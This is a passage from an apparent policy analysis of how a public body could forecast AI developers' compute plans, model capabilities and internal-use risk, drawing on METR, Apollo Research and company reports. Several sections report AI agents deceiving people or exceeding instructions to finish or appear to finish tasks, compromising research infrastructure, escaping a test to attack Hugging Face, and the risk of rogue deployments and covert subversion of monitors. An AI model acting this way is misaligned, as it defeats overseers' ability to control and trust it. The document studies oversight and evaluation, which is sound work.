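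The dollar cost of a run is ambiguous too. A quarter of $5.93 billion is about $1.5 billion, but Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, so a run on chips already under contract adds little to its bills. The main cost is the revenue those chips could have earned. In the first half of 2026, each dollar that Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in $6.84. At that average, $1.5 billion of compute would have earned about $10 billion, though the additional customers would probably have paid less. A scorekeeper would have to say which cost it was estimating.

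### Companies that publish less

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so it will now have to publish accounts every quarter. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI has submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the SEC, but Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that OpenAI does not plan to list until next year. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, outsiders have to rely on leaks, interviews and occasional company statements, though the SEC may already have much of the information they want.

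A supplier's filing can reveal information about a developer that has not filed. In May SpaceX published a prospectus for its own share sale. A passage quoted by Willison (2026) disclosed that SpaceX was training a model called Grok 5 at Colossus 2, and that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Investors learned of this contract five months before Anthropic published its own prospectus. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) calculated the contract's total value. By October further deals between the two companies had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion, so an estimate based on the May filing would have been too low by a factor of 2.7.

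Large suppliers reveal less about individual contracts. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors points out that Google and Amazon report their Anthropic deals only as part of much larger totals in their filings. A contract worth $15 billion a year is a large part of SpaceX's business, so its investors need to know about it, but Google can include a contract of that size in its cloud division's backlog.

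Google and Meta also develop frontier models, and their AI spending is part of each group's total capital spending, which covers buildings, chips and other lasting equipment. Google's chips also run its search engine and video site and serve its cloud customers. Anthropic is one of those customers, so adding Google's capital spending to Anthropic's commitments would count some chips twice. Leased chips create the same risk. In some deals, a separate company borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, so the company's debt and Anthropic's rent both fund the same chips.

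Capital spending also pays for several years of use. Suppose a group spends $100 billion on equipment that lasts five years, or $20 billion a year. If training and research take up between 5 and 25 per cent of the equipment's use, the group spends between $1 billion and $5 billion a year on them. The estimator would then need the same assumptions about price and final run as for Anthropic, and the top of the resulting range would be more than 60 times the bottom. A sharp rise in a group's capital spending is good evidence that it expects to need more computing, but very weak evidence of what it plans to train.

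The most useful addition to any of these companies' accounts would be a breakdown of how many chip-hours go to customers, experiments, final training runs and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. If a public body knew that a final run had taken 20 to 30 per cent of the research compute, the 13-fold range would shrink to a fourfold one. If the company reported the run's H100-equivalent hours, the estimate would no longer depend on price, and a utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent would leave only a 1.7-fold range.

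To estimate a developer's plans, a public body would need to know how the developer plans to allocate its chips in the coming months, as well as how it allocated them last quarter. When Anthropic postponed its November run, its minimum payments to Google and Amazon stayed the same. An official could not have detected the change from the bills alone, but would have seen in the planned allocation that the chips were moving to other work.

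## Forecasting what a planned model will be able to do

Even an official who knew exactly which chips a developer had set aside for its next training run would have to work out what the finished model could do. CBO similarly estimates how many people will claim a more generous benefit, but it can look at how people responded to earlier increases. A model finished a year from now may depend on training methods that nobody has invented yet.

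### From compute to capability

Models get better at predicting the next token as developers give them more compute, and the improvement follows a smooth curve. Engineers measure it by the loss, a number that falls as the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results. For a developer that divides its compute well between parameters and data, it works out at roughly

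loss = floor + k ÷ C^0.15

C is the training compute, k is a constant, and the floor is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Increasing compute tenfold removes about 30 per cent of the loss above the floor.

OpenAI used the same kind of curve to accurately predict the final loss of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Nobody has an equally good formula for predicting a model's skills from its loss. An official who knows how far a model's loss will fall still doesn't know whether the model will be able to break into a bank's network.

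Developers also learn to get the same performance from less compute, but estimates of how fast vary widely. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly three times a year. Aaron Scher, a researcher, argued in an analysis he posted in December 2025 that the gain might be about 60 times a year. Part of the gap may exist because Scher measured how little compute developers needed to match a capability that some model already had, which is easier than reaching it first because they can copy methods and train on a stronger model's outputs.

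Suppose a developer trained its best model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a public body learns that the company will train another with 10²⁷ FLOP a year from now. If training methods become 3 times as efficient in the meantime, the new model will match one trained with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP using today's methods. If they become 60 times as efficient, it will match one trained with 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. These estimates differ by a factor of 20 even though the public body knows exactly how much compute the developer will use.

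The official can recover some of that accuracy from the past. Compute for frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, so another fivefold increase should bring roughly another year of normal progress, whichever efficiency estimate is right. The estimate matters when a plan departs from the trend. If capability rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency gain), then

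years of normal progress = log(G × A) ÷ log(5 × A)

where G is the planned growth in compute and A is the year's gain in efficiency.

| Planned growth in compute | Progress if efficiency gains are 3× a year | Progress if they are 60× a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 years | 0.7 years |
| 5× (the trend) | 1.0 years | 1.0 years |
| 25× | 1.6 years | 1.3 years |

A developer that stopped buying compute would lose more than half a year of progress if efficiency improved slowly, but less than a third of a year if it improved quickly. So the faster methods improve, the less a public body learns from a compute plan. The formula understates the loss because it assumes that a company with no new chips would find better methods just as quickly, when finding them takes experiments that also need chips.

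Reinforcement learning is harder to extrapolate, since developers have used it on a large scale only since about 2024. If it takes up 1 per cent of a run's compute, a developer can increase it tenfold and raise the total by only 9 per cent. Once it takes up half, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Some of the rapid gains of the past two years may have come from the early phase, when scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total compute, in which case they could slow down even if spending doesn't. The gains also vary by task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, explains that the technique works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction.

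Finally, a forecast of what a planned model will be able to do is incomplete without a budget, because what a model can do depends on how much its user spends on running it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an attempt to measure this in dollars. METR gave six models a program for training a small language model, which volunteers had already made very fast, and let each spend up to $10,000 per attempt on making it faster. Human experts' labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. METR calculated the budget at which a model and a human would achieve the same improvement, and got figures between $0 and $3,300. The model was the better buy only below that budget. The two newest models gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of two older ones turned out to be noise.

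### Extrapolating a measured trend

A forecaster can skip most of this chain by measuring what successive models could do and extrapolating the trend. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays software, machine learning and security specialists to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in those fields, and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on every task, then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

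A model with a two-hour horizon can be much more likely to succeed on some two-hour tasks than on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The estimated doubling time depends on which models the forecaster includes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Poleg, who tracks METR's later results, puts the doubling time at 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023. In January 2026, METR estimated it at 89 days for models released since 2024.

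Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's newest results on 20 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who relays a report in The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This is a second-hand account of a rounded figure, but it gives a starting point. If a working week is 40 hours, then

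horizon in a year = 40 hours × 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Growth in a year | Horizon in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 17× | 686 hours, or 17 working weeks |
| 4 months | METR's chart before the update, according to Newsroom America | 8× | 320 hours, or 8 working weeks |
| 7 months | METR's original paper, models since 2019 | 3.3× | 131 hours, or about 3 working weeks |

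At the fastest rate, a model could do a job that takes a skilled person four months, but at the slowest it could only do one that takes about three weeks. An official deciding how closely to watch a company's internal use of its next model would want to know which of these to expect.

Recent progress fits the fast rates better. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. In the little over nine months before GPT-6 Astra's release, the three rates would have raised that to about 45, 25 and 13 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is closest to the first figure. This is only one comparison, though, and METR changed its tasks in between.

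Errors in the starting point can affect a forecast even more than errors in the growth rate. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite had too few tasks that the strongest models failed. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". With a doubling time of four months, that interval becomes a range of 42 to 528 hours a year ahead. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, whereas the three doubling times in the table differ only by a factor of about five.

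The November update added longer tasks, which should help for a while. But if horizons reach 686 hours, METR will need to know how long people take to complete tasks of that length. Paying three specialists $150 an hour to attempt one such task would cost about $309,000. It would take four months even if they worked at the same time, and newer models would be out by then. A public body that wanted its own measurements would have to pay the same or rely on experts' guesses about how long a task takes.

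The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, so it does not depend on one set of tasks. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, and places the models on a single scale. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 3.7 months at OpenAI's rate and every 4.3 months at Epoch's. These figures agree well with METR's recent ones, but the rule was itself derived from METR's results.

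*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects that no measure of AI capability has equal units. A degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that a rise from 140 to 145 points on a capability index is the same improvement as a rise from 160 to 165. A forecaster can still predict the index itself, but statements such as "progress has doubled" are harder to justify, and any threshold on the index is somewhat arbitrary.

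### Expert panels and structural models

A panel can forecast things that have no trend line, such as the effect of a new law on a developer's release dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asks AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, for probabilities and reports the median. In 2022 it ran a tournament that included four questions about AI benchmarks. In 2025 it found that superforecasters had on average given the actual outcomes a probability of about 10 per cent, and the specialists about 25 per cent. The largest error was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where superforecasters had put the chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 at 2.3 per cent and specialists at 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google reached that standard in July 2025.

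People who work on the measurements have also been too cautious. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she went slightly higher in case progress was speeding up. Within weeks METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast "much too conservative" ten months before it was due. The time horizon of a working week that METR found in November is at about her 80th percentile. Her median was too low but her range was reasonable, so a public body that had published the whole range would have served its readers quite well.

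A developer that confidentially tells an official the size of its next training run won't want a panel of 200 forecasters to see it. The official could instead ask a small group under confidentiality rules, or ask a large panel about several possible runs without saying which one is planned.

Structural models replace the panel's judgement with equations. A typical one includes the growth of compute, the number of researchers, and how much AI speeds up their coding and their choice of experiments. In these equations, each generation of AI models helps build the next. Fist and colleagues cite a simple version from METR which estimates that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. An official can use a structural model, unlike a trend line, to answer a scorekeeper's question directly, by running it with and without a developer's planned purchase and comparing the results.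 However, several important numbers in the model, such as how much research slows when experiments are short of chips, are largely guesses.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published the best-known forecast of this kind, a scenario called *AI 2027*. The scenario also depends on METR's measurements. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group as calling them "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In February 2026 the group graded its 2025 predictions and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace. For example, it had predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, but the best model that summer scored 74.5 per cent.

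The scenario's forecasts for 2026 have a mixed record. Naam points out that the scenario had models by now doing coding tasks that take people months, far longer than the working week that METR measured. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), judges that AI's speed-up of AI research is several months ahead of the scenario. Coding ability is one of the main causes of that speed-up, so if it is behind the forecast while the speed-up is ahead, the scenario may have the connection between them wrong.

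### Benchmarks and real research work

Developers have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

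The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* counted only tasks that agents finished alone. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. They completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models.

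These figures imply a 50 per cent horizon of perhaps two or three hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with a working week on METR's tests. For 80 per cent success, Naam estimates horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and finds that extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He concludes that the forecasters' charts are badly misleading about real work, and that the gap is growing.

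Part of the gap arises because METR times contractors who have never seen the task, while someone who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Real requests can also be vague or impossible, though Naam allows for some of this in his OpenAI figure. The remaining gap is still large, and METR's own results are consistent with it. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

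Naam's claim about the rate of improvement is less secure. In October OpenAI's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at that level of success had more than doubled in seven months. The 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October, so the rate depends on how reliable a model has to be. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

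The right measure depends on the danger an official is assessing. A 50 per cent benchmark horizon may be a fair guide to cyberattacks, because an attacker can try a break-in many times and knows at once when it has worked. The internal figures are a better guide to how fast a company can automate its research, which depends more on messy work and on reliability.

Changes in the use of agents may also give early warning that a developer is about to speed up. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of agents a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Spending measures effort rather than results, but a fourfold increase in two months should prompt an official to ask questions.

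### What private information adds

METR tested the value of inside information at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, in a study separate from its later embedded team. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German translation of METR's report, lists what Anthropic showed METR, including compute figures for different kinds of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for models Anthropic had not yet built. No public body is known to have seen as much of the information a capability forecaster would want.

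METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the rate on Anthropic's version of the ECI was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

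Outsiders had struggled to see any of this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an April report that found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But Fist and colleagues noted in August that Epoch's benchmarking showed no recent speedup. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. Even informed people guessed low. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

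Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times the old pace of progress when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that it was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. At 1.7 times the old pace, a year brings about 20 months of old-style progress, and at 1.9 times about 23. The 95 per cent interval runs from 18 to 34 months, so the secret data changed the estimate by much less than the remaining uncertainty. METR and Anthropic researchers were both unsure how to interpret the data they had.

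Private information helps more with the starting point. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so METR could see scores that the public would not see for months. If a developer's internal models are four months ahead of its products and the time horizon doubles every four months, an outsider who extrapolates from the products starts at half the true value. Access to scores for unreleased models removes that error, and a public body could ask for them without learning how the developer achieved them.

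A public body could also use checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training. OpenAI's success with GPT-4 suggests that a company can predict a training run's final loss well before the run ends, and an official who saw the same loss curve could notice an unexpected jump. Checkpoints from pretraining are little help in predicting what reinforcement learning will add later. Developers' own forecasts would help with that, especially if the public body kept them and compared them with the results. It could already do this with the dates that companies estimate under the EU's Code of Practice.

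In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these private estimates as very weak evidence because staff answered quickly and faster individuals do not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Researchers also still disagree about what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both could be right, since spending also pays for staff and experiments. An official would need to know the cause, because the acceleration may reinforce itself if AI is driving it, but will probably slow with budget growth if spending is.

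The public cannot settle the question from METR's report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing what drives the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a reasonable argument for redaction, but it applies less to a public body that keeps the evidence confidential. Such a body would have had good reason to examine it, because METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration under way at the time (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

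### When the plan changes

An accurate forecast of a planned model's capabilities is no use if the developer trains a different model. OpenAI changed its plans several times in 2026, even before its 11-day halt in September. On 20 July it temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence of dangerous cyber capabilities.

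According to the company's September post, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the week after the August restriction, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent and made up for about 85 per cent of the loss. Those percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. An outsider who could measure total chip use perfectly would have seen almost no change, even though work on the company's most advanced model had dropped by more than half.

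Release plans also changed when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Someone who predicted in early September that OpenAI would soon have a stronger Astra model and release it in October would have been right about the model but wrong about the release. Forecasts of capability therefore need to be separate from forecasts of release, and an official concerned about internal use would care more about capability.

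An AI forecaster could borrow CBO's rule of estimating a bill as written. It would estimate what a model could do if the developer trained it with a stated amount of compute by a stated date, and separately estimate the probability that the developer would do so. The forecaster could then score both estimates. If the run went ahead as planned and the model was weaker than expected, the capability estimate would be wrong. If the developer cancelled the run, the capability estimate would remain untested, and the forecaster would learn only how well it predicts cancellations.

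## Judging the risk of models in internal use

An official who expects a developer to have a more capable model next spring also has to judge what that model might do inside the company, where staff may use it for months before customers do. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the fullest attempt to judge this so far. It covers how four companies were using AI agents between 16 February and 16 March. A public body trying to assess developers' plans would face most of the same problems METR did, although METR did not try to assess plans itself.

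### How METR made its assessment

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable models at the time, released or not, including the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

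METR then wrote a private report for each company and one public report about all four. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit some of its reports to companies for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response.

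The report is about one danger, which METR calls a "rogue deployment". This is a set of agents running autonomously without any human's knowledge or permission. METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one.

METR assessed the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and what the companies told it about their own use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. METR also considered what evidence was missing, since more dangerous agents would probably have left more signs in the outside world.

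The agents' motives were harder to establish. METR collected incidents from published documents, the companies' private accounts and its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had tried to conceal. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

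To assess opportunity, METR examined the companies' safeguards. The strongest models needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. Monitoring systems already in use had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, although the systems varied in quality.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this second conclusion to weaken substantially within months.

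The evidence on motive is probably the weakest part. A post on Redwood Research's blog argues that alignment assessments, which look for unwanted tendencies in a model, are less reliable than developers claim, and that METR's report depends on them too. The post acknowledges that METR seems less confident in them than the companies are. METR also gave little weight to tests meant to measure a model's tendencies directly, which answers some of the criticism. But an agent's past misbehaviour on hard tasks is only an indirect guide to whether it would try to escape control.

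The conclusion was also out of date when readers got it, because METR published it about nine weeks after the assessment period ended. If time horizons double every four months, the strongest agents could by then handle tasks about 40 per cent longer. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. That fits METR's warning about the coming months, but it is not evidence of whether METR judged February and March correctly, because METR had not said how likely such an event was.

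### Companies that could leave unnamed

Any company could withdraw from METR's exercise for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have named a company that withdrew. Four companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and then left because it disliked its private report.

Suppose ten companies join an exercise like this and four of them have agents that would worry an expert. Two of those four withdraw, and so does one of the other six. The public report then covers seven companies, two of which (29 per cent) have worrying agents, although the share among the original ten is 40 per cent. The report would make the industry look safer than it is, even if every statement in it were accurate.

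METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the exit option and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that they are wrong. But it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which an official would need when deciding which developer to visit first.

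Part of the pressure on evaluators comes from hoping to be invited back. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this hope gives them a reason to be kind, and that the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, cannot deal with this. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) similarly describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess.

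A public body could solve the exit problem more easily than METR can. If the law required every frontier developer to take part, none could leave. Even in a voluntary scheme, the body could publish which developers it had invited and which had finished. METR may have had to choose between letting developers leave silently and having no pilot at all, so its choice was defensible for a first attempt, but it would be a poor rule for a permanent system.

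### What a risk score would need

METR made a reasoned judgement about a period that had already ended, whereas CBO puts a number on something that has not happened yet. To turn a judgement like METR's into something like a CBO estimate, an estimator would need to define the harm, choose a baseline, give a range of probabilities and have a rule for revising them. Some of these elements already exist.

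| Element | In METR's report | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Defined harm | A rogue deployment, judged by how hard it would be to stop | SB 53's catastrophic risk, defined by the scale of the harm and how a model causes it |
| Baseline | None | No agreed convention |
| Probability range | None; METR uses words such as "plausibly" | Ranges for capability forecasts, but not for the harm that follows |
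| Rule for revising | A tentative plan to repeat the exercise in late 2026 | Updates under SB 53 and the EU Code, often on the developer's own schedule or triggers |

Defining the harm is the easiest part, though METR and California define different things. METR defines a rogue deployment, which is one way harm could happen but might do no damage if the company found it within an hour. California's SB 53 sets a minimum scale of harm and lists the ways a model might cause it: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the control of its developer or user. A rogue deployment would probably fall under the last of these. An estimator could therefore combine the definitions by estimating the chance of a rogue deployment, then the chance that it does enough harm to count as catastrophic.

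The probabilities are much harder to estimate. CBO could estimate the cost of railway spills because the Department of Transportation had records of them, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. A short period without a catastrophe would rule out very few estimates of the risk. Suppose four companies each use advanced agents for a year. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 per cent per company per year, all four would avoid one 96 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent, they would all avoid one 66 per cent of the time, and at 50 per cent, about 6 per cent of the time.

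An estimator could instead put numbers on METR's three conditions and multiply them. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that agents have the means, a 10 per cent chance that they have a motive if they have the means, and a 10 per cent chance that they have an opportunity if they have both. The chance of all three is then 0.4 per cent. If each number could be twice as high or half as high, the result could be anything from 0.05 to 3.2 per cent, a 64-fold range. By comparison, the estimate of what Colossus 2 could train had a threefold range when the main facts about the site were known.

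Such a wide range may still be useful if it comes with a baseline. Suppose a company plans to give its staff a new model in January. One group of experts estimates that the chance of a catastrophe in the following six months is between 0.2 and 1 per cent if staff keep using the old model. Another group estimates that it is between 0.5 and 3 per cent if they switch to the new one. Subtracting the first range from the second gives a change of between minus 0.5 and plus 2.8 percentage points, so an official could not be sure that the plan adds risk.

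If the same experts considered both cases together, they might agree that the new model is two to four times as dangerous as the old one, whatever the old one's risk is. The plan would then add between 0.2 and 3 percentage points to the risk. That is still a 15-fold range, but every estimate in it is an increase. For a harm of exactly $1 billion, the added expected loss would be between $2 million and $30 million. The true figure would be higher, because $1 billion is the minimum damage that SB 53 counts as catastrophic, and the worst cases would account for most of the average.

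Developers do compare new models with old ones, but in different units. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on a set of tests. Each test checks whether the model does the right thing with a particular input. If a new model does the wrong thing on 2 per cent of inputs and the old one did on 4 per cent, the new model is twice as safe by this measure. But if staff give the new model three times as much work of the same kind, it will do the wrong thing 50 per cent more times in total than the old one did.

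Test results also don't carry over reliably to real work. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is hard to ensure results are informative about a model outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said that assessments become less accurate as they widen from one model to a whole system and then to many agents working together. Officials most need these tests for internal use, but internal use at a frontier developer often involves many agents, and the tests are least accurate there.

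METR plans to repeat its exercise in late 2026, which is sensible for a small non-profit. But by mid-December, nine months after the first assessment ended, time horizons would have grown nearly fivefold if they doubled every four months. A public body could instead revise its estimate whenever a developer finished training a stronger model, gave agents new permissions or had a serious incident. This rule would be simple to write, but the body would need prompt notice of all three events, which existing laws do not reliably provide.

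### The order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government and Anthropic disagreed in public about how dangerous a model was. On 12 June, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Lutnick cited national security powers and told the company to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5.

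The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it also restricted internal use. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

The public knows the government's reasons mainly from Anthropic, which said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials believed someone could bypass a safeguard meant to stop people from using Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). If officials were right, the worry was serious, because experts think models of this kind could greatly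 speed up attacks on banks and other businesses with old, interconnected computer systems.

According to LBC (2026), Anthropic answered that it had worked with the government on safety before the launch, and that rival companies' models were similarly good at finding minor bugs. If attackers could already get the same help from another company's model, Fable 5 added little to that baseline risk, and removing it would achieve little. The government could have replied that the bypass gave access to much more than minor bugs, or that a foreign attacker would find Fable 5 more useful than its rivals. Without the evidence, outsiders could not tell which side was right.

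An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, said there was "no neutral way to settle" the dispute. CAISI tests Anthropic's models and has the right expertise, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Anthropic was defending its own product. The government and Anthropic were already on bad terms because the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026).

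To examine this dispute, an independent estimator could have tried the suspected bypass on Fable 5, given the same tasks to rival models, and reported how much more an attacker could do with Fable 5 than without it. It would have needed to see the government's evidence in confidence and, ideally, to have access to the model before launch. METR's standard time horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so an estimator that started on launch day would still have been testing when the letter arrived.

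### Checking a developer's claims one by one

An outsider can also check the developer's claims about the overall risk instead of estimating it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. It focuses on the danger of scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. "Subversion" here means a model's attempt to undermine its own alignment or controls, or those of its successors.

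- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The developer would detect reasoning that led towards it.

Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI covers these four subjects. In its announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo says it will publish one report on training and another on the other three, and will say which questions it could not assess.

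A specific claim is easier to disprove than a general judgement. One confirmed attempt would disprove the third claim, but it is hard to say what would have disproved METR's "plausibly". Even a specific claim can be hard to prove, though. Suppose a company has 10 million records of its agents' work, and an evaluator reads 10,000 of them at random and finds no attempt at subversion. By a standard statistical rule, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that attempts occur in no more than about 0.03 per cent of the records. Even if the evaluator would recognise every attempt, there could still be attempts in about 3,000 records.

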